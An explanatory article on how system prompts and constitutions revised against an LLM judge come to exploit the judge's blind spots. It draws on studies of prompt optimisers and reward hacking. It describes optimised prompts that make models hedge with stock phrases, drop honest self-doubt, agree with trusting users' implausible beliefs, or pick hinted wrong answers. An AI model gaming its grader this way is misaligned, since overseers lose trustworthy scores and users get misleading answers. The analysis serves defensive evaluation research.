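# Overfitting behavioural specifications to the LLM judge that validates them

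## What does it mean to fit a specification to its judge?

A behavioural specification is a text meant to govern how a language model behaves. The simplest kind is a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a user's conversation with the model. A constitution is a list of rules or principles, and a model spec is a longer document in which a company sets out how its models should act. Checking whether such a text works by reading thousands of replies is slow, so developers often have a second language model score the replies against written criteria. They revise the text and score again until the score is high enough.

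The second model makes mistakes, though, and a specification revised many times against its verdicts can come to fit those mistakes. A statistical model overfits when it matches accidents of its training data and then does worse on new data. A specification can likewise overfit both its test questions and the model that scores it.

### A shop assistant that should admit uncertainty

A fictional online shop for kitchen appliances puts a language model on its help page and gives it a one-page fact sheet: returns within 30 days, delivery in three to five days, and a two-year warranty on motors. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The specification is a three-sentence system prompt. The model should answer customers' questions, use the fact sheet, and admit when it is not sure. The last instruction matters most to the shop, because a confident wrong answer about a warranty costs money.

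The model that writes the replies is called the policy model, after the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks an agent's next action. The judge is a language model that scores each reply against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The shop's rubric has two criteria: the reply addresses the customer's question, and if the fact sheet does not settle the matter, the reply tells the customer so. A reply passes if the judge finds that it meets every criterion that applies.

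The developer writes 50 customer questions for testing. The sheet has the information to answer half of them ("How long do I have to return a kettle?") but not the rest ("Can the blender jug go in the dishwasher?").

### The revision loop

The developer runs the first draft on all 50 questions and sends the replies to the judge, which passes 30. In most of the failures, the model guessed. The developer adds a sentence telling it not to guess at product features, and 37 replies pass on the next run. The blender question still fails, so the developer tells the model to say it does not know if a customer asks about putting the blender jug in the dishwasher, and 38 pass. The developer then tries asking for shorter replies, but discards that edit because it lowers the score. In the last edit, the developer tells the model to open any doubtful reply with "I may be mistaken, but", and 48 pass.

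A developer drafts a specification, samples replies, has an LLM judge them, reads the failures, revises the specification and repeats. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes human experts developing constitutions in a similar loop of writing rules, testing them, observing failures and revising. Companies also sell tools for this process. OpenAI's AgentKit, a set of developer tools launched in 2025, includes prompt optimisation in its evaluation component.

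A specification can be fitted to its judge in much the same way whether a person or a program does the editing. The judge influences the text in two ways. Its verdicts show the editor what to change, and its score determines which drafts the editor keeps. Both happened in the shop, where no optimiser was running. A developer who reads verdicts, edits, and keeps the higher-scoring draft is running the same search as the software, but more slowly. A person does know things the judge doesn't, and may refuse a silly rule even when it scores well. A person also tries far fewer drafts, so there are fewer chances of finding one that happens to suit the judge's errors.

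This is why it helps to name judges and prompts by how they were used. A design judge is one whose verdicts guide revisions. A held-out judge is one whose verdicts played no part in writing, revising or choosing the specification. It stops being held out once the developer reads its verdicts and changes a sentence. Prompts can likewise be split into a design set for revising drafts, a selection set for choosing among them, and a test set for measuring the chosen draft once. The shop's developer used the same 50 questions for all three purposes.

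### How automatic optimisers revise a prompt

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, built an optimiser called ProTeGi that turns written criticisms into edits. Its model is gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in which a program works out the direction that makes the error worse and steps the other way. ProTeGi's "gradient" is a piece of prose about what is wrong with the prompt. In their main set-up, one round goes like this:

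1. Run the current prompt on a batch of 64 labelled examples and collect the errors.
2. Show a language model the prompt together with four of the errors and ask why the prompt could have produced them. Collect four such criticisms for each group of errors.
3. Give each criticism back to a language model, along with the prompt, and ask for a rewrite that fixes the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each rewrite, to try out nearby wordings.
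5. Draw eight of the new candidates per parent prompt, score them on small random samples of the data, spend more of the budget on those that look promising, and keep the best four.

The next round starts from those four, and the procedure runs for six rounds. The original tasks were yes-or-no classifications, such as spotting hate speech or sarcasm. They were scored without an LLM judge, by comparing the model's answers with labels already in the data.

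ProTeGi needs only a small change to work with an LLM judge. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on essay questions from Swiss law exams, with a language model grading each answer between 0 and 1. Because these grades don't mark answers as simply right or wrong, they counted an answer as a failure if it scored lower than the benchmark's original prompt had on the same question. They split the questions into three separate sets, with 60 in a design set for generating criticisms, 240 in a selection set for choosing among draft prompts, and 2,541 in a test set for the final measurement.

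GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), keeps a growing pool of prompts, whereas ProTeGi carries forward only a few. It first splits its training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores a seed prompt on every selection task. Then it picks a prompt from the pool, runs it on a small batch of feedback tasks, and gives a language model the prompt, the policy model's steps, the scores, and any written feedback, which can include the rubric criteria that a reply failed. The language model proposes a revised prompt, which GEPA runs on the same batch. If the average score improves, GEPA scores the revision on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

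The "Pareto" part governs which prompt GEPA revises next. GEPA finds the prompts that score best on each selection task, discards any that another prompt dominates across the tasks, and draws at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on many tasks. It does this because a search that always revises the current leader tends to get stuck refining one idea. In the shop, a draft that handled warranty questions better than any other would remain a candidate even if its average score were mediocre.

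The language model that rewrites the prompt never sees the selection tasks, which helps keep it from copying their details into the prompt. But the scores on those tasks still determine which prompt is chosen. If an LLM judge supplies the scores, its errors affect both the small-batch check and the final choice.

Some optimisers work on a constitution rule by rule. In MAC (Multi-Agent Constitution Learning; Thareja and colleagues), one model applies the current rules to a batch of documents, another studies the mistakes and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and two more write new rules or edit existing ones. MAC keeps a change only if it raises the score on that batch, retries a few times if it does not, and periodically checks the whole list on validation data. The main task was marking private information in legal, medical and financial documents, again scored against labels.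 The resulting rules are easier to audit than a long block of prompt text because a reader can consider the purpose of each one separately. But MAC uses the same acceptance test as the other methods, and if an LLM judge did the scoring, a bad rule could be accepted as easily as a good one.

### Fitting the prompts, the judge or the rubric

The shop's sentence about the blender jug fits the prompts. It fixes one of the 50 questions but doesn't help a customer who asks whether the food processor's bowl can go in the dishwasher. Pryzant and colleagues give another example. Their starting prompt asked a model to detect jailbreak attacks, meaning attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules. One missed attack was a message asking about child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. After one round of criticism and editing, the new prompt asked whether a message was related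 to child grooming instead of whether it was a jailbreak attack. In the law-exam study, one prompt gained a warning not to stray from one article of the Swiss criminal code to two others, which helps with very few exam questions.

Testing on new prompts reveals this failure. On all four of ProTeGi's datasets, scores on held-out test examples peaked after about three rounds. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the process either overfit the training data or got stuck in a local optimum. Using a different judge on the same questions would not reveal the failure, because the reply about the blender jug is correct and any competent judge should pass it.

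The phrase "I may be mistaken, but" fits the judge. The model now writes "I may be mistaken, but the jug is dishwasher-safe up to 70 degrees", and it has made up the temperature. It doesn't tell the customer that the shop's information leaves the question open, so the reply breaks the rubric. The judge passes the reply anyway because the phrase sounds like doubt. This is a false pass, an output that the judge accepts although it breaks the specification's intent. The judge makes the same mistake whenever the phrase appears, so it has a blind spot, a kind of output on which it repeatedly errs in one direction.

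New customer questions would not expose the problem, because the phrase works on those too. A second judge scoring the same replies with the same rubric can expose it, provided it does not share the first judge's blind spot. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied models trained against a judge rather than prompts edited to satisfy one, but the same reasoning applies. When a panel of three stronger judges scores the same replies to the same prompts with the same rubric, any disagreement with the training judge must come from the judging. They then used a language model to sort 53,447 cases in which the training judge had credited a criterion and the whole panel had rejected it. In 36%, the reply met only part of a compound criterion. In about 35%, the judge credited something that the reply had left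 unstated or unsupported, as the shop's judge does. In the rest, the judge credited a reply that was merely on the right topic or offered a related idea.

A judge can also err in the opposite direction, which may be more of a problem for a specification about uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested were biased against wording that signals doubt, even when the wording didn't change whether the answer was correct. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models scored job interviews, with hedged answers averaging 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. Revising the shop's prompt to satisfy a judge like that could remove honest admissions of uncertainty before anything else.

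Fitting the rubric is harder to spot because it can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the developer's last edit had instead told the model to always say that the shop's information may not settle the customer's question. The model would then hedge about the 30-day return window, even though the fact sheet states it. The reply would still pass both criteria, because it addresses the question and the rubric doesn't penalise unwarranted doubt. Replies to similar questions would also pass, and any other judge that applied the rubric faithfully would pass them too.

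A fresh rubric, written from the shop's intent without copying the old list, can reveal the omission. So can a judge that has no rubric and simply decides which of two replies is better. Mahmoud and colleagues tried the second approach and found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model as it was before training. Training had mostly improved completeness, meaning whether a reply mentioned the listed items, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined. A rubric-free judge also has preferences, and one that favours replies without hedging would mark down the shop's honest replies. The developer can use disagreements between the judges to decide where to look, but a person still has to read the replies.

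A single prompt can fit both the judge and its rubric. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran the prompt optimiser GEPA on a word puzzle in which a model links two words through a chain, each neighbouring pair belonging to a common phrase ("step" and "game" both appear in "step up your game"). The model also had to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader, another language model, read the whole reply, so an honest criticism could lead it to reject a good link. One optimised prompt ended by ordering the model never to "express doubt about your own answer". It scored 0.63 with the grader but 0.24 on Biddulph and Carroll's measure of what they wanted, which scored the chain without the commentary and gave separate credit for real self-criticism. The prompt fits the judge because the judge's verdict on a link depended on how confident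 the model sounded, which it should not have. It also fits the rubric, which gave no credit for the self-criticism the user had asked for. Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimiser to look for exploits and shown it replies from a model already trained against the same grader, so this run is good evidence of what such a prompt looks like but not of how often ordinary revision produces one.

### Real improvement raises the score too

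A rising score can still reflect some real improvement. Suppose an employee who knows what the shop wants reads the replies to the 50 questions, and accepts 28 from the first draft and 36 from the last. The judge passed 30 and 48. The proxy gap, meaning the judge's average score minus the score that a trusted measure would give, has grown from 0.04 to 0.24, but the assistant has also improved. Of the 18 extra passes, seven came from telling the model not to guess, which is what the shop hoped for, and ten came from the stock phrase. The last is the reply about the blender jug, which the employee also accepts because it answers that question well. The shop would need to test new questions to see that the sentence behind that reply doesn't help anyone else.

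The judge's score counts all 18 alike. A real gain should survive changes to the prompts, the judge and the rubric, and surviving one of those changes does not guarantee surviving the others. In the law-exam study, prompts tuned to either of the two judges also raised the other judge's scores on unseen questions, for all four policy models. This is good evidence that the prompts were not merely fitted to the questions or to one judge's quirks. Elganayni and colleagues also read ten of the most improved answers and found fuller, legally plausible analysis. But the improved answers were all longer than the old ones, and both judges used the same grading instructions, so the prompts may still have been fitted to the rubric.

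## Why does repeated revision find a judge's errors?

A judge's score can rise because the model behaves better, or because the judge makes more mistakes in the draft's favour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses notation that separates these causes. R is the intended reward for one reply, which in the simplest case is 1 if the reply does what the specification's author wanted and 0 otherwise. R̂ ("R-hat") is the reward the judge gives the same reply. Averaging R and R̂ over many prompts and replies gives J, the true pass rate under a specification, and Ĵ, the pass rate the judge reports. The proxy gap is Ĵ − J.

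So Ĵ equals J plus the gap, and a developer who keeps the draft with the highest Ĵ selects for both. Which of them rises depends a lot on what a sentence of text can easily change. In the kitchen-appliance shop, an edit has to make the model recognise questions that the fact sheet leaves open in order to raise J. It can raise the gap just by making the model write "I may be mistaken, but", which almost any model can do. The same thing happens outside this invented example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that copying a judge's favoured vocabulary raised one pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% while precision at finding defects stayed the same.

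The problem gets worse as the easy real gains run out. Suppose the true pass rate and the proxy gap vary independently across a batch of drafts, and both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. On average, the real share of a draft's lead over the batch average is then 3² / (3² + 4²), or 36%, so a draft that scores 10 points above average is really 3.6 points better. If the standard deviation of the true pass rate falls to 1 point in later drafts while the gap varies as much as before, the real share drops to about 6%.

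Real gains seem to run out early. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

### A phrase that the judge likes

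Suppose that 70% of the shop's replies are good. The judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A new draft adds wording that leads the judge to accept 80% of the bad replies. The replies are otherwise no better or worse than before.

| | Share of all replies | Accepted under the old draft | Accepted under the new draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 70% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Bad replies | 30% | 6.0% | 24.0% |
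| Judge's reported pass rate | | 72.5% | 90.5% |

The report rises by 18 points and J stays at 70%, so the proxy gap grows from 2.5 to 20.5 points.

Measuring the judge's accuracy beforehand does not solve this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the formula that links the true rate, J, to the reported rate, Ĵ, when a checker's error rates are fixed. For the old draft it is Ĵ = 0.20 + 0.75 × J. A developer who had measured those error rates on ordinary replies and applied this formula to the reported 90.5% would conclude that 94% of the new replies were good. But the new wording has changed the error rates, and the formula is now Ĵ = 0.80 + 0.15 × J. A draft that used this wording and gave no good replies would score 80%, higher than the original draft. The score also reflects real progress much less than before, since ten points of true improvement now add only 1.5 points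 to it.

On 1,000 new customer questions, the same judge would still be expected to report 90.5%. The larger sample would make this wrong estimate more precise but would not correct it. A held-out judge that still accepted 20% of the bad replies would report 72.5%.

### Luck among equally good drafts

Choosing the highest-scoring draft can inflate the reported score even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a developer writes 20 drafts, all with a true pass rate of 70%, and tests each on its own 100 independent prompts. Each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 8.6 points too high on average. The developer would then report about 78.6% for a draft that is no better than the other 19. Statisticians call this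 the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize's value.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 4.7 points for four drafts to about 11.5 for 100. Using four times as many prompts halves it. It also shrinks if every draft is tested on the same prompts, as in the shop. An easy set of prompts then raises all the scores alike, and only the luck that differs between drafts inflates the winner's score. If half the variance is shared, the 8.6 points fall to about 6.

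These amounts are large compared with the gains optimisers often report. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined a GEPA run with 100 selection tasks and nine fully scored candidates. Selection noise was about 3.8 points, while GEPA's measured gain was 1.3 points.

Hu and Tang's experiments isolate luck well because they scored answers against a key instead of using an LLM judge. When their loops chose among rewrites using 16 items, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they used 256 items. Luck and real improvement can both be large in the same run. In sorting questions by type, GEPA's reported gain with 16 selection items was 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. In sorting banking queries, its reported gain was 18.8 points, but the real gain was about 1.2.

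Fresh prompts remove this kind of inflation. The winning draft's luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so its expected score on them is 70%. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were off by about 6 points. The prompts stay fresh only until the developer uses their scores to choose again. Having a second judge score the same replies would not have removed the inflation.

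Luck can also make an optimiser seem to have discarded a better draft. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) searched the archives of 12 optimiser runs for the candidate that did best on the test data. On average, that candidate scored 0.021 higher than the prompt the optimiser had returned. After correction for picking the best of several noisy scores, the difference was −0.001. The candidates in each archive were practically equivalent, so choosing among them by luck made the score inaccurate but did not make the prompt worse.

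### Errors that revision can and cannot exploit

A judge can score every draft wrongly and still rank the drafts correctly. If it adds 0.1 to every score, the proxy gap is always 0.1 and the order doesn't change. A pass-or-fail judge whose error rates don't depend on the draft, such as one with Ĵ = 0.20 + 0.75 × J, also always gives a better draft a higher expected score, though the developer needs more prompts to detect the difference.

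*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports a similar result for training a model against a checker that makes random errors. The model improves as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and the errors mainly slow learning. Errors do more harm when they depend on something that training can make the model write. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checkers used in training and conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.02% on a maths test, against 75.85% without the flips. Tolerance varies between models, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Egashira and colleagues instead used a checker whose one flaw was that it rewarded wrong answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

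A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up as a design judge. A judge that errs on 15% of replies regardless of the draft may be safer to revise against than one that errs on 3% but always passes replies containing a certain phrase. The second judge looks better because the phrase is rare in ordinary replies, but revision can make it common.

A small change in behaviour can exploit a large error, while a large change may exploit none. Wahi shows this with a model that gives three outputs, each a third of the time. None is any good, but the judge gives full marks to the second. One change to the model moves most of the probability onto the first output, a large shift with a KL divergence of 0.280. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero if they are the same. The proxy gap falls from 0.33 to 0.15 because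 the model gives the second output less often. Another change raises the second output's share from 33% to 40%. The divergence is only 0.013, but the gap rises to 0.40.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more extreme version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a reward signal's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while behaving almost exactly as before and being no more useful. This cannot happen when scores have a ceiling, as they do when an LLM judge gives a pass or fail or a mark between 0 and 1. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined also seemed to have light tails. When errors are bounded, a small enough shift in behaviour can widen the gap by only a limited amount. In Wahi's second example, the limit is about 0.08 and the actual increase was 0.067.

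### Do short prompts and few revisions prevent overfitting?

A short prompt can hold far less detail than the billions of weights that training adjusts, and trying ten drafts is a much smaller search than a training run. One might therefore expect that a short prompt can't overfit much.

This is mostly right about memorised questions, because three sentences can't hold the answers to 50 customer questions, and a reader would notice answers written into the prompt. It is partly right about luck, because testing four drafts instead of 20 roughly halves how much luck inflates the score.

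It is much less convincing about blind spots. A phrase that fools the judge works on every doubtful question, so it needs no more space than a good general rule. Trying fewer drafts lowers the chance of finding such a phrase. If one proposed edit in 20 hits a blind spot, the chance of at least one hit is 23% with five edits and 64% with 20. But one hit is enough, because an edit that raises the score by 18 points is well above the noise and the developer keeps it. Optimisers that show the rewriting model the judge's comments may need fewer attempts, because their edits aren't random guesses.

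Wahi's paper compares three ways of changing what a system outputs: training its weights, selecting among several sampled replies, and editing its prompt. The usual form of selection is best-of-n, in which the model writes n replies and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n can shift behaviour by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Capping the prompt's length does not usefully limit the divergence. Suppose that the shop's model originally opened one doubtful reply in 1,000 with "I may be mistaken, but", and that a single sentence in the new prompt makes it do so every time. The divergence on those questions is at least log 1,000, or 6.9. Best-of-n would need about 2,700 replies per question before its limit allowed a shift that large.

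Limits on editing are also looser than they sound. Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that a cap on edits per round doesn't cap the total over many rounds.

The comparison does support the objection in one respect. If training can produce every behaviour that a set of prompts can, then the largest proxy gap training can produce is at least as large as the largest those prompts can produce. This doesn't show whether a search will find the behaviour with the largest gap, or where the judge's errors lie. Wahi calculated an example with five possible outputs and an initial average true reward of 0.31. The example compared a restricted method, which stood in for prompt editing, with best-of-n and with a flexible method that could move probability anywhere.

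When the judge overrated two rare, poor outputs, the restriction helped. True reward under best-of-n rose to about 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10 as n grew, while the restricted method ended at 0.60. When the judge overrated the most common output, which was worthless, the restricted method lowered true reward to about 0.04 and raised the judge's score to 0.87. These are exact calculations on an invented case, not experiments with language models, so they can't show how often either pattern occurs. They do show that a restricted method isn't safe in itself. A shop assistant that already guesses confidently, with a judge easily satisfied by a polite phrase, looks more like the second pattern.

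### Earlier measurements with reward models

Much of the theory here comes from work on reward models, neural networks trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Developers train language models to score well on them, and can take this training too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

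The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

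Their analysis also separates noise from systematic error. If true quality and the proxy's error vary independently, as in the example with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points, the gold score lags behind the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation pushing replies into regions where a pattern the proxy learned no longer holds. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get long enough.

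A rise and fall in true reward is only one of four possible outcomes for best-of-n and similar methods, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). True reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the amount of preference data matters, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence allowed and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Past a certain point, optimising harder therefore gains nothing without much more data. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fitted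 this relationship.

None of these curves gives a developer a safe number of prompt revisions. Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, because a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. Their gold standard was also a model, so the experiment doesn't measure any mismatch between that model and what people want. Developers can't locate the peak from the proxy's score, which rises both before and after it. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method for finding the peak, but it needs true rewards, or scores from a stronger evaluator, for a sample of replies.

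## What has happened when instructions were optimised against an LLM judge?

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 optimised instructions against automatic scores, mostly from LLM judges, and reported enough to check at least part of the result. Some of the gains held up, but in other cases the score rose while the behaviour stayed the same or got worse. The checks range from 19 held-out cases marked by the judge used in the optimisation to thousands of exam questions marked by a different one, so they could not all have detected the same problems.

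### Higher scores without better behaviour

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's field report, covers several months of automatic prompt optimisation at work, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one group of tasks, the policy model had to decide whether a clause broke the rules, quote the offending text and explain the problem. An LLM judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of them. Nothing in its earlier edits had suggested this change. The edit raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving the model's precision at finding defects.

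Wahi treats the whole gain as camouflage, but some of it may have corrected an earlier mistake. The explanation judge had also failed sound explanations because they lacked a standard phrase. In one case, the model objected to a revenue target in a services agreement because the contractor could not control it, while the reviewer had objected that such a target belonged in a different type of contract. Both objections are valid, but the judge failed the model's explanation. If many of the original failures were like this one, 23.1% was too low, and the preamble helped some good explanations pass as well as disguising bad ones. Measuring the proxy gap would require reading the explanations from before and after the change. Wahi reports that precision was unchanged but gives no figures for it.

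Biddulph and Carroll measured the gap directly on three tasks whose scoring they had deliberately made faulty. One was the word-chain task. In another, a user describes an implausible belief, such as being tracked through a device in their body, and notes on earlier conversations show whether the user trusts AI or double-checks it. The judge rewards agreement if the user is trusting, but sensible qualities such as empathy and a realistic explanation if the user is sceptical. The third task is a multiple-choice test in which half of the questions include a hint towards a wrong answer, and picking the hinted answer earns the score. A program scores this test by comparing letters, so it needs no LLM judge.

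The table gives the highest-scoring prompt that the optimiser GEPA found for each task. The intended score is Biddulph and Carroll's measure of what they wanted, and the last column covers only the cases where the exploit was possible.

| Task | Source of the optimised score | Optimised score | Intended score | Replies using the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, six kinds of hint | Answer key | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
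| Implausible beliefs | LLM judge | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | LLM judge | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

GPT-5-mini gave both scores for the implausible beliefs. For trusting users, only the criteria changed, so that gap comes from a bad rubric, not from the judge misreading the replies.

Like the word-chain prompt, the others in the table come from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll told the optimiser to look for exploits. They did this because the models that rewrote the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest any, probably because of their safety training. Without this instruction, exploits were much rarer on the two tasks with an LLM judge. On each task, only one of nine ordinary runs produced prompts that led to the exploit more than 60% of the time. One in nine is a rough estimate from tasks built around a known flaw, but it is the closest these studies come to a rate for ordinary optimisation.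 On the hinted questions, optimisers usually found the exploit quickly.

### Wrong labels and broken parsers

A judge that follows its instructions exactly can still mislead the optimiser if the labels it relies on are wrong. In Wahi's contract work, a program labelled a clause compliant whenever the reviewer's feedback lacked a certain string, even if the reviewer had described a violation in a comment. One agreement was labelled compliant although it lacked legally required tax clauses. The policy model correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the flag as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the prompt worse at detecting violations.

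Comparing the label with the reviewer's comment would have revealed the error immediately. A held-out judge would not have helped if it had received the same label, and new cases might not have helped either, since the same program would have mislabelled some of them.

In another of Wahi's cases, an optimiser was revising the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, trying to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the program that read its output hit errors and silently recorded a 3 every time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the placeholder prompt. The mistake at that point came from the selection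 rule, which kept whichever prompt had the lower error, and not from a model's judgement. A count of unreadable outputs would have exposed the problem.

Wahi's report is good evidence that such failures happen in ordinary work, but weak evidence of how often they happen. The ten test suites hold between 9 and 100 cases, most of them fewer than 20. Each pass rate comes from a single run, all the models belong to one family, and outsiders cannot rerun the systems. A score of 23.1% is not possible on any of the ten suites taken whole. It would fit three passes out of 13, so the jump to 80.0% may rest on very few cases. Wahi also gives inconsistent accounts of the gutted prompt, writing that only a human audit caught it but elsewhere counting it among the changes that automatic checks had stopped.

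### New prompts, same judge

Wahi also reports a success on the largest suite, which had 100 contract cases, 81 of them available to the optimiser. After one round of optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on those 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and this is the only result Wahi defends as evidence of generalisation. The gains amount to nine more passes among the 81 and two more among the 19, though, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the number of passes by one. The result is therefore weak evidence against the prompt having been fitted to its test cases. Because an LLM judge marked both groups, it can't show whether the prompt was fitted to the judge.

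The same limit applies to a Google DeepMind study, *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its "constitution" is a list of good and bad strategies for editing a prompt. An editing model uses the list to change another model's behaviour, so it isn't a behavioural specification in the usual sense. One task was to edit an image caption until the generated picture no longer matched it, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the match. With the optimised list, the success rate on unseen captions rose from 83.6% to 97.0% for the image model Imagen 4, and from 70.8% to 87.1% for DALL-E 3.

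The Gemini judge that produced these final scores had also labelled the examples used to optimise the list. Some of the new successes could therefore be captions that Gemini misjudged even though the picture matched. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the judge was reliable and did not separate its weaknesses from those of the image models. This doubt doesn't apply to their other two tasks, which were scored by ordinary programs, one that counted words and one that solved equations.

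### Gains that another judge confirmed

Elganayni and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a prompt is fitted to its judge. For each of four policy models, they tuned one prompt using verdicts from Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, and another using verdicts from DeepSeek-V3, a stricter judge. Both judges then scored both prompts on the unseen law-exam questions. The table shows each prompt's gain over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100.

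| Policy model | DeepSeek scores the DeepSeek-tuned prompt | DeepSeek scores the Qwen-tuned prompt | Qwen scores the Qwen-tuned prompt | Qwen scores the DeepSeek-tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +7.17 | +5.45 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +3.50 | +4.20 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.92 | +6.51 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +12.06 | +6.74 | +5.77 |

In all eight transfers, prompts tuned with one judge also gained under the other, but the Qwen-tuned prompts gained more under DeepSeek than the DeepSeek-tuned prompts gained under Qwen. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that a strict judge's feedback leads to "judge-specific overfitting" and advise developers to optimise with a lenient judge.

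The results give this conclusion little support. A prompt overfitted to DeepSeek should do especially well when DeepSeek is the judge, but DeepSeek preferred the Qwen-tuned prompt for three of the four policy models, and Qwen preferred it for all four. The simpler explanation is that the DeepSeek-tuned prompts were weaker regardless of the judge.

Averages over the four policy models point the same way. After adjusting for the smaller gains under Qwen, prompts had an advantage of only about 0.2 points when marked by the judge they were tuned on. The DeepSeek-tuned prompts gained 4.2 points under DeepSeek and 3.1 under Qwen, while the Qwen-tuned prompts gained 6.7 under DeepSeek and 5.7 under Qwen. For single policy models, the same calculation gives anything from −5.1 to +4.1, so some prompts may well have been fitted to their judge. Only for gpt-oss-120b did each judge score the prompt tuned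 on it higher than the other prompt, as overfitting would predict, and the difference under DeepSeek is small enough to be noise.

Elganayni and colleagues also cite the wording of the prompts as evidence. DeepSeek's feedback led to restrictive rules, such as leaving out any fact the question doesn't mention, and to very narrow ones, such as the warning about particular articles of the criminal code. Qwen's feedback led to flexible outlines that let the model skip sections it didn't need. But narrow rules are a sign of fitting to the design questions, and any judge's feedback could have led to them. Each combination of judge and policy model also had only one optimisation run. An unlucky search could produce a weak prompt with either judge, so the advice to prefer lenient judges needs support from more runs and more judges.

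For one policy model, Elganayni and colleagues also optimised against an ensemble that used the lowest of its judges' scores. The ensemble's score rose by only 0.79 points, not much more than the statistical uncertainty. The resulting prompt gained 0.99 points under Qwen alone and lost 0.78 under DeepSeek alone, the only negative transfer in the study. Elganayni and colleagues think that the judges' conflicting feedback gave the optimiser no clear direction. A single run can't settle whether ensembles make poor design judges, but it does show that adding judges can prevent real improvement as well as false gains.

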